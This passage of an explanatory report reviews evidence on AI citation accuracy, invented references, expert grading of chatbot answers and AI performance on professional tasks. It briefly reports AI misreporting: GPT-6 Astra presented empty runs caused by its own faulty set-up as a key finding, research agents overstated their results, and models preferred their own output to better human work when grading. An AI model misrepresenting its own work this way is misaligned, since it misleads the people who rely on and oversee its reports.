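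Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited source supports the sentence, so a true sentence fails if it cites the wrong source and a false one passes if it repeats a source's error. The method is also strict in two ways that may lower the scores. It checks each sentence against one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two pages could fail both checks. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation was meant only for the last one.

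Letting models do more research made their citations less likely to support their claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages about as often as before. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many pages to draw on, which fits the mistakes Hirsch and colleagues found in summaries of several documents. But part of the fall may come from the study's method, because a model that has read more pages probably writes more sentences that combine information from several of them.

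This is consistent with the gains on FACTS. Models there made three to five searches on average to find one short answer, while a long report needs support for dozens of separate claims.

### Invented references

When a system cites a page it has just retrieved, the program can copy the address and title. When the model writes a citation from memory, it has to produce the authors, title, journal, year and page numbers as it would any other text. Each of these is a rare fact, but the format is so regular that an invented reference looks just like a real one.

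Even a correct answer can have an invented source. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did better than the average senior trainee on an orthopaedic surgery exam, but a third of its references either were invented or misrepresented the source. This happened with both right and wrong answers, so the model could evidently reach the right answer without the paper it cited.

Invented references were common in earlier models. A 2023 study found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented 18% to 55% of the references in literature reviews (cited in Rao and Callison-Burch, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026)). Later comparisons found rates from 11% to 57% across ten models (*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026)) and from 14% to 95% across 13 (*GhostCite* (2026)). Zhao, Wang and colleagues conservatively estimate that scientific papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references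 to works that don't exist (*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026)).

These rates are a poor guide to current products with search, but newer models still invent references without it. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi turned search off and asked three models for recent papers on the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one. DeepSeek-V3 had invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. About half of the invented references lacked an identifying number that a reader could look up, compared with 14% of the fully accurate ones. But three invented references had a number that led to a real paper.

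Search makes fully invented references rarer but leaves many smaller errors. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and authors for each of 931 papers and asked for full references, with search on. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. A second step that compared each reference with a publisher's record raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3%.

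Results from other fields are mixed. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that ChatGPT-5 invented 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.6% of its legal citations, a higher share than some older models. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, the medical search product OpenEvidence invented none of its 47 citations. Illingworth's impression that invented references have almost disappeared is therefore plausible for someone who uses a good model with search, though none of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

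#### Checking links automatically

Software can easily check whether a web address works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, also looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has no copy, the model probably invented the address, although the page may have existed without being archived. By this test, ten systems, mostly from 2025, had invented 3% to 13% of the addresses they gave. The archive had no copy of any dead link from four OpenAI models, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses from memory even though they had search.

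In the study, Google's research agent invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, compared with 4.8% for models that searched only once. Nearly three quarters of the two agents' links came from Google's, so their combined rate of 10.7% mostly reflects that agent.

When Rao and colleagues let GPT-5.1 check its own links and replace bad ones, dead links fell from 16% to 0.6%, so developers could largely eliminate them. The check doesn't show whether a working page supports the claim it is cited for, and pages that don't are now a more common problem than dead links.

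### When memory and documents disagree

Suppose a model learned in training that the museum opened in 1968, and it retrieves a page that gives 1974. Its training will push its answer toward 1968 and the page will push it toward 1974, because the model has no separate step for deciding which to trust.

A model that retrieves a single page usually follows it. Wan and colleagues summarise earlier experiments as showing that models largely accept retrieved text that conflicts with what they learned in training. But Schuster and colleagues cite evidence that when pages disagree with one another, models tend to follow the one that matches what they already learned. A popular misconception in the training text could therefore affect an answer even after the model has found a page that corrects it.

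Rao and Callison-Burch also see signs that the models rely partly on memory for references, because their accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, even with search on. But some of that gap may arise because search engines take time to index new papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't explain that drop, because both groups appeared after the model's October 2024 knowledge cutoff, so it probably doesn't explain all of the 27.7-point gap either.

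#### What makes one page win

Wan and colleagues tested how models choose between conflicting web pages. They collected pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agrees with it. For example, if a passage is paired with six opposing passages, once in each order, and the model agrees with it in 9 of the 12 trials, its win rate is 75%.

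The researchers then edited the passages to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or even lowered it. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question. Relevance to the question mattered more than the signs of credibility that people look for. An expert could reasonably object to an answer that relies on a page written to match popular searches instead of a careful review that uses different words.

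The experiment had important limits, though. It used models that are now very old, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. The models received no address or date for a page and were instructed to use only the text. A person would also struggle to judge a source from an anonymous 365-word passage.

Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. They measured a source's influence by how much the probability of an answer changed when they added the attributions. Most of the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. Most also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers, although a large audience isn't always a sign of reliability.

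Repetition easily overcame these preferences. When a social media user's claim appeared twice and a government agency's claim once, every model moved towards the social media claim, by an average of 30 points. The second copy came from the same user, so it added no evidence. When the claim appeared once under two users' names, the average shift was only 6 points. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed.

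Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only partly. Extra training worked better, removing up to 79% of the effect in one small model. All of these models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so current products may handle such conflicts better. But many web pages copy one another, and a search for the museum could easily return three travel sites with the same wrong year and one town website with the right one.

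### Choosing the right literature

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Software can check the first and, less reliably, the second, but judging the third often requires knowledge of the field.

Models differ greatly in the sources they cite. Rao and colleagues put questions written by experts in 32 fields to three models with search. Reddit accounted for 18.2% of the links from GPT-5.1 and less than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Reddit post can be correct, and may be the best source on how people use a product. But a pharmacologist who sees one cited for a drug interaction has good reason to find the answer unconvincing, even if the post fully supports the claim.

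Experts can also be satisfied with the articles a model chooses. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, compared ChatGPT-5 with three specialised AI tools and PubMed, the standard medical database, on questions about a type of pacemaker treatment for heart failure. Three heart specialists rated the articles without knowing which tool had found them. ChatGPT-5, with search available, did best. Typically, 90% of its articles were relevant and 60% were among the key references the specialists had chosen.

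The specialists chose 12 key references for each topic (ten original studies and two reviews). A list of ten articles that includes six of these therefore has half of the literature they considered most important. They could choose only from articles that the tools or earlier reviews had found, so the true share may be lower.

Di Febo and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-5 to list as many clinical studies on each topic as published systematic reviews had included. The two lists overlapped by 42%. Some of the model's other studies may have been good choices that the reviews' criteria excluded, and the specialists rated nearly all the shared studies highly relevant. But a reader with only the model's list could check every citation, find that each supported its claim, and still not know that an important trial was missing.

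## What experts found when they judged answers in their own fields

When experts grade AI work in their own fields, their ratings depend heavily on the task. An AI system diagnosed hard medical cases far more accurately than the general physicians it was compared with. Yet when a research institute gave six leading models a set of tasks, none could do any of them to the standard the institute expects of its own staff. Both results date from autumn 2026. Much of the earlier evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, so it is better evidence of how experts judge answers than of how good today's answers are.

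### Ten experts and two chatbots in 2023

One of the first such tests began within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) recruited ten experts from their own networks, in fields including toxicology, quantum information, linguistics, opera and ballroom dance. Each expert wrote five common questions and five niche ones. ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for search, answered all 100, and the experts rated each answer on several 1-to-5 scales.

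The answers averaged 4.5 for coherence and 4.2 for conciseness. Accuracy scores were more mixed. The experts put 111 of the 200 answers in the top two categories and 38 in the bottom two, and seven of the ten experts gave at least one answer the lowest mark. The toxicologist, for example, asked about one type of acid build-up in the blood, and ChatGPT listed the causes of another. Sourcing scores were much worse, and only 30 of the 200 answers scored above the minimum.

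Niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower for accuracy than common ones. Models could still be bad at rare facts, because several of the niche questions that Peskoff and Stewart print don't require any. One is whether a competitive dancer should seek the opinions of a wide variety of judges, which a model can answer sensibly without recalling anything obscure.

The averages are also hard to interpret because the experts had different ideas of what accuracy means. The opera expert asked whether the soprano Maria Callas was American. ChatGPT scored 1 with an answer of no, though it noted that she was born in New York. YouChat answered yes and scored 2. A neuroscientist took off only one point when YouChat left out a long-running controversy about a research method, while a geoarchaeologist gave the lowest mark to an answer that went beyond the evidence. The linguist gave one answer a 2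 for being invalid, but added that some linguists would agree with it.

The neuroscientist rated one answer completely accurate even though it cited a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. In radiology, a ChatGPT answer wrongly attributed to the American Thyroid Association a recommendation to biopsy all thyroid nodules larger than 1 cm.

Even so, seven of the ten experts would have recommended the chatbots for general questions about their field, compared with six for Wikipedia. Only three would have recommended ChatGPT for professional use, and none would have recommended YouChat.

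Malaviya and colleagues applied the same idea to 32 fields in *ExpertQA*. The experts who wrote the questions also judged whether the answers were true and supported by their sources. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, cite a survey of studies in which people evaluated computer-generated text. Only 28% of those studies used domain experts.

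### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience through NASA's Langley Research Center. Because few people know a paper better than its author, each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. The model, Mixtral 8x7B, received up to 60 sentences retrieved from the papers and was instructed to answer only from those.

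Each scientist then spent two hours reviewing the answers. They first read the answers and commented aloud, without guidance on what to look for, and then went through a checklist of 34 questions about particular kinds of error.

| Fault | Noted without the checklist | Noted with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Had the right idea but wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
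| Left out finer details | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Failed to connect the parts of the answer | 8 | 1 |
| Used too many words | 8 | 0 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

*Number of scientists, out of ten. The second count seems to leave out faults that a scientist had already noted.*

The scientists readily noticed when the model had misunderstood their work, but they mostly overlooked invented citations. Only one of the ten set out to check the references. Another found a mistake because the model got the scientist's own name wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the others didn't know that models invent citations, or had too little time to check. (Their table counts eight scientists who found such errors with the checklist, but their text names only five.) An expert's approval of an answer is therefore weak evidence that its references are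 sound, even when the answer is about the expert's own paper.

Some of the faults would have been hard for an outsider to notice. One scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, and Mixtral answered with a list of processes that included reflection, refraction and absorption, which might look thorough to a layperson. The scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name suggests, and that those three are different processes.

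The same scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, and Mixtral described their properties and uses. The scientist said most of that was true, but "it's not the question that was asked". A fact-checker who checked each sentence separately could have approved nearly all of the answer.

Omissions can do similar damage. In an earlier stage of the project, an expert asked about the main limitations of a modelling method. Mixtral's answer covered the computing power required but left out the paper's central point, that the other problems arise because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

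In that earlier stage, two scientists and a language model developer separately described the faults in 68 answers. Of the 49 different labels they used, 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. For an answer about how a team had tested an array of microphones, the developer noted that important information was missing. The scientist identified the missing information as the main early test, which had taught the team most of what it later used to improve the array.

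#### What the scientists asked

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also sorted all 188 questions from the two stages by type. Only nine asked the model to confirm or deny a fact, and another 24 asked for technical details such as equations or settings. More than half fell into four groups that require judgement: evaluating the research, comparing methods, putting the work in context, and considering its practical uses. A test such as AA-Omniscience, in which each question has one short answer, measures little of this judgement.

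However, the instructions allowed the scientists to write probing questions, including ones that required interpretation or drew on several papers. In everyday work, they might ask for equations more often and critiques less often.

The scientists also disagreed about what makes an answer good. One praised the model for admitting that it couldn't read a paper's figures, calling this "a very virtuous response", but others found such admissions frustrating. Some wanted more technical detail, while others complained of too many words.

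Mixtral 8x7B was a fairly small open model, and much better ones have long since replaced it. It could not read figures, and it received at most 60 sentences, so some of the omissions may have come from the retrieval step rather than the model. A current model that reads the whole paper would surely make fewer of these mistakes. The scientists' habits, especially their failure to check references, are more likely to remain the same with newer models.

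### Rules that change and rules that differ by place

Questions about voting or benefits matter to many more people than questions about microphone arrays, and the right answer can change overnight. For its autumn 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The topics ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

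The graders judged the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. The answers to many questions were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. These results are better than the international broadcasters' study of news answers might suggest, though the two tests used different questions and standards.

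Outdated information was one recurring fault. Some chatbots gave an old figure as current or did not account for a policy change. Someone checking what support they are entitled to could make a costly mistake as a result.

Another fault was giving one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, people need photo ID to vote in person in a UK general election, but not in an election to the Scottish Parliament. Someone who asks "Do I need ID to vote?" hasn't said which election they mean, so a short answer can be wrong for some readers.

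Daily repetition also shows something that a single test can't. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 90% of days. If two experts each ask it once, on different days, the chance that one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

or 18%. They could then disagree about the chatbot even if they applied exactly the same standard. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

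Chatbots seem to handle new false claims worse than old ones. In an analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal family disputes, and multiple chatbots gave misinformation. A fake image from yesterday may not have any written corrections yet, whereas an established myth has usually attracted years of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because some chatbots still gave misinformation after the charity had published its own fact checks. Either their searches did not find those articles or the models did not use them properly.

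A chatbot can also avoid errors by declining to answer. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* examined 300 answers to 100 questions about the UK general election of July 2024. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Gemini often declined. OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models, but a grader would still have to decide whether a refusal is better than an answer that is probably right.

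An answer can also direct people to poor choices. *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that some AI tools answered one question by putting dubious paid services ahead of free ones. A consumer expert would object to that order even if the answer described each service correctly.

### Where an AI system beat doctors

Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system, MAI-DxO, outperformed a group of generalist physicians at diagnosing simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. Because medicine requires a great many facts, the result suggests that models are not weak at everything except mathematics and code.

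| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials for the hard cases. Even on the emergency cases, they were wrong 53% of the time, compared with 20% for the system.

The comparison is limited because the physicians were generalists, while a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist. Real patients, unlike simulated ones, might also forget a symptom or refuse a test. And the study measured whether the diagnosis was right, not whether a doctor would have found the explanation convincing. A correct answer can come with a poor explanation, as it did on the orthopaedic exam, where GPT-5 supported some of its correct answers with invented references.

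Still, like the farm mechanic's poisoning, these cases test reasoning as well as memory, and the system can check its guesses against each new test result. A doctor could therefore be right that a chatbot's account of a disease is superficial and still make more diagnostic errors than the system.

### Professional tasks at a research institute

Most jobs require more than correct answers. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies progress in AI, tested the best AI agents of early 2026 on tasks he picked from his own job. The agents failed all of the tasks, though he expected this to change before the end of the decade.

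The group then built a larger test, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

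A score of 65% does not mean that the models could do 65% of the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones, and someone would still have to find and fix what they missed. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. This is a demanding standard, since a person's first draft often needs revision too.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study on language models and set too low a limit on how much text they could write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own set-up had caused them.

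The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose a tested model gets 80% of the questions right whenever it has room to finish. If 22% of its runs end without an answer and count as wrong, its measured accuracy is

0.78 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

or 62%. A reader might accept that figure, because nothing about 62% looks odd. Someone who has run such experiments would want to know why so many answers were missing.

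The models also had trouble judging what to include in design work. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to understand, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks. For instance, they could propose promising research directions but had more trouble turning one into an experiment that somebody could run.

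Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

#### The November results

Newer models did not change the overall verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ substantially in professional work.

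On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, if not of an employee. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. It is therefore risky to let a model grade its own work, or to use one as the only judge of whether a human or a model did better.

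The test's main weakness is that it covers only one organisation. Epoch's staff wrote the requirements and judged the results, and people who have spent years developing a house style may be strict about departures from it. But Epoch works in a technical field with plenty of data and code, where one might expect current models to do especially well, so the failures are harder to explain by a lack of specialist facts.

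### Are the ideas new?

An answer can be entirely correct and still tell an expert nothing new, so a complaint about originality is different from a complaint about truth. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested originality directly in AI research. They asked agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

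The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that the AI "will claim otherwise". These were early results based on a single human innovation, so another comparison could turn out quite differently.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 research agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Maier reports that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

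In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. Most of the experiments used fairly small open models, so an agent could check a result by running the experiment again, which a historian or a doctor usually can't do.

Other experts have been more impressed. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Ethan Mollick, a business professor, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to carry out original academic research. Mollick liked the result, and Mowshowitz calls it interesting and useful. Mollick describes the model as almost a general intelligence, or a "jagged" one, meaning that its abilities are very uneven. The trial was informal and had no blind grading.

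#### A new proof and a complaint about credit

Experts have found something to criticise even in mathematics, where AI systems have resolved dozens of well-known open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

A committee of five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but objected that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.

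A proof checker tests only the logic, not whether someone else had the idea first. So the committee could accept all the mathematics and still find that the work fell short of what researchers expect of one another. A physicist who reads only the AI's account might also misjudge how much of the argument is new.

Experts who grade difficult technical work can also be wrong, as the corrected marks in *TheoPhysEval* showed. People who disagree about a calculation can recheck it and find the mistake. It is harder to settle whether a geoarchaeologist was right to mark an answer down for overstating the evidence.

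### What programmers say about their own work

Programmers who used the leading models in autumn 2026 were often enthusiastic. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, and its writers used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. They concluded that the model belongs to a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. They declined to assess OpenAI's larger claims about it, including its results on scientific benchmarks, because they did not feel qualified.

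These writers praised the model in the field they knew and reserved judgement on other fields. This contradicts a simple version of Gell-Mann amnesia, in which people find fault with a source in their own field and trust it in others.

*I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) gives a similar account from a single developer, who already ran his personal agent on Anthropic's models and considered GPT-6 Astra a level above them. His earlier praise for Claude Fable 5 is more relevant to the experts' complaint. He liked how much the model knew, how well it found the right item in a lot of text, and how rarely he had to correct its output.

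Such accounts are much weaker evidence than a graded test. The writers chose their own tasks, knew which model they were using and did not publish an error rate. People who write newsletters about AI are also probably keener on it than the average programmer. But these writers used the models for far longer than the two hours the NASA scientists spent, and a programmer who uses a tool every day has a practical reason to notice its mistakes.

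Their experience is also compatible with Epoch's results. Astra could write a program that ran an experiment, and a programmer might reasonably admire the code, but Astra could still draw the wrong conclusion from the missing answers.

### Six kinds of complaint

The experts' objections fall into six broad types. The table gives one example of each, with the model that produced it.

| Complaint | Example | Source | Model |
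|---|---|---|---|
| False | Causes of the wrong type of acid build-up | Peskoff and Stewart | ChatGPT in 2023, since replaced |
| Outdated | An old figure given as the current one | Full Fact | Leading chatbots of 2026 |
| Unsourced | Invented details in a citation | Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, since replaced |
| Incomplete | A method's main limitation left out | Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, since replaced |
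| Badly weighted | A faulty set-up presented as a key finding | Hong and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Unoriginal | Existing ideas reused in research tasks | Hong | Leading models of November 2026 |

The types overlap. A UK-wide answer about voter ID is incomplete for a general audience but false for a reader who wants to vote in a Scottish election. Asked how diffractive optics are made, Mixtral gave a mostly true answer about their properties and uses instead. One grader might call this incomplete and another badly weighted.

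They also need different remedies. An up-to-date search can correct an old figure, and software can compare a reference with a publisher's records. Neither would have helped Mixtral identify exponential growth as the main point of a paper it already had, or helped Astra recognize that its missing answers were a fault in the experiment.

A closed-book test with short answers would detect only false and outdated statements. The other four complaints can apply even when every sentence in an answer is true, so an expert may still be dissatisfied with a new model that makes far fewer factual errors.

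## Why experts in different fields reach different verdicts

A programmer and a historian can get equally reliable answers from a model and still disagree about how good it is. One may notice a larger share of its errors than the other, and they may check its answers differently and want different things from them.

### How many errors a reader notices

Suppose an answer makes 30 factual claims, and each has a 98% chance of being true. If errors are independent, about 45% of answers contain at least one error, by the same arithmetic as for the 30-step problem (1 − 0.98³⁰). If a reader spots a share *d* of errors, the chance that they notice at least one in an answer is

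1 − (1 − 0.02 × *d*)³⁰

| Reader | Share of errors spotted | Answers in which they notice an error | Chance of noticing any error in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80% | 38% | 99% |
| Layperson | 5% | 3% | 26% |

After ten answers, almost every specialist has caught the model in a mistake, while about three in four laypeople have not.

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that a reader's chance of spotting one doesn't depend on the others. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer answers would contain any, but those that did would often contain several. Experts also miss some kinds of errors. The NASA scientists, for example, noticed misreadings of their papers but mostly missed invented citations.

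If the specialist also objects to 1% of the true claims, they will find fault with 54% of answers, although only 45% contain an error.

The 80% and the 5% are invented, but *EduPanel* (2026) measured a detection rate. Experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the errors where the system reported something that wasn't in the video, and 40% of those where it missed something that was. In the example above, a reader who spots 44% of errors would notice an error in 23% of answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that participants with a relevant background missed some errors in chatbot answers, even though they knew the purpose of the experiment.

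Engineers did much better on a different task. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 150 templates for engineering exam problems. Before the templates were used, three engineers from each of five branches reviewed them, with four planted defects mixed in for each branch. All 15 engineers rejected all four defects in their branch. These defects may have been easier to spot than those in the teaching assessments. But the engineers could also check a problem by working it out by hand, which nobody can do with an opinion about a lesson.

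Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) suggest in *Generative Chatbots AIn’t Experts* that experts expect familiar material to be easy to process, so they notice when something feels off. Novices, they suggest, expect difficulty and don't take it as a warning. The article is a commentary without new data, but it may explain why a specialist can distrust a paragraph before finding the mistake in it.

One elementary error can spoil an expert's opinion of a model, partly because people usually learn the basics first. A pianist who can play a sonata, for example, can also play a chord. An expert who sees a model get something basic wrong may therefore conclude that it can't do anything harder. That inference is sensible for a student but poor for a model, which may fail at an easy task and succeed at a difficult one.

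### Ways of checking an answer

Programmers can find errors they didn't suspect, because a broken program often crashes. A model that can run the program itself may fix an error before the programmer sees it, so some of the code the programmer judges has already passed a check.

A mathematician can check a proof just by reading it. To check the year a museum opened, someone has to find a record, but the record settles the question. To explain why a medieval town lost its wool trade, a historian has to weigh tax rolls against letters, and a colleague with the same documents may reach a different conclusion.

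Two experiments suggest that the best help for a reader depends on what they are checking. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people AI predictions for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its predictions got 48.5% right, while those who also saw language-model explanations got 72.5% right. The second group still overcame wrong predictions only 47.5% of the time.

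In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. They worked faster with relevant passages than with the whole document, at about the same quality. A language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also made them faster, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate.

The difference may arise because a reader can check an explanation of an LSAT argument against the question itself, but can't check a description of a document without reading the document. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a suggestion.

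### How well graders agree

Researchers often measure agreement between graders with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two graders agree on 91% of answers. If each approves half of the answers, they would agree on 50% by chance, and κ is 0.41/0.50, or 0.82. If each approves 90%, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Kappa can therefore be low because nearly all the answers were good.

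Gull and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each solve 60 engineering problems. Three engineers from the relevant branch graded every response without knowing which model had written it. The engineers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.966 on whether the final answer was right, 0.880 on whether the response reached the required intermediate results, and 0.781 on whether each step was correct.

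The engineers could disagree about steps in more ways, because a step can be wrong, unconventional but valid, or not really a claim. Some of the disagreement probably came from individual engineers grading inconsistently. When they regraded a few responses, they agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.828, on a closely related version of kappa.

They also seem to have judged the reasoning largely by its result. The correctness of the final answer almost perfectly predicted whether they called the reasoning sound. They marked 178 steps as wrong in the reasoning behind correct answers, but 175 of these were calculation errors, which they apparently forgave.

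These were exam problems with answers that a computer can calculate. Historians grading an essay have no final number to compare, so they might agree no more than the engineers did on steps, and probably less. Physicians may fall in between, since they can often confirm a diagnosis but may disagree about whether a frail patient should take a blood thinner. Repeating the experiment in medicine and history would test these predictions. The ten experts who graded chatbots in 2023 applied very different standards of accuracy, but each graded different questions, so their scores can't be used to calculate a kappa.

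### Code that passes its tests

Software seems to be the easiest field to check, yet a program that passes its tests may still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this difference using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software. An automatic grader tests each model's patch, a proposed change to the code.

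Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three Python projects. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

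The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had one attempt with no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work. The gap may therefore be smaller in practice. But even the leading models of autumn 2026 scored only a little over 50% on FrontierCode, which measures whether a change is good enough to accept.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) gave agents repair tasks together with requirements taken from real code reviews. Of 644 repairs that worked, 221 (34%) broke at least one requirement. Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that the tests in these benchmarks sometimes accept only one solution because they were written to check a specific change. This seems to have had little effect on METR's results, since the maintainers checked 27 problems and found only one with a valid patch that the grader had rejected.

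Acceptance is an imperfect measure too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research that found that projects accept most of the changes proposed by the coding agent Claude Code, but that a person revises nearly half of the accepted changes first. In an older study of 659,501 proposed changes, having worked on the project before and knowing its maintainers improved a contributor's chances of acceptance more than including tests did.

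Two programmers can therefore disagree about the same model. One needs a script to rename some files, runs it once and is happy with the result. The other has to maintain a codebase for ten years and objects to a patch even though it works. The second programmer's complaint is closer to the historian's, because it concerns judgement and convention as well as correctness.

### Rarer questions and higher expectations

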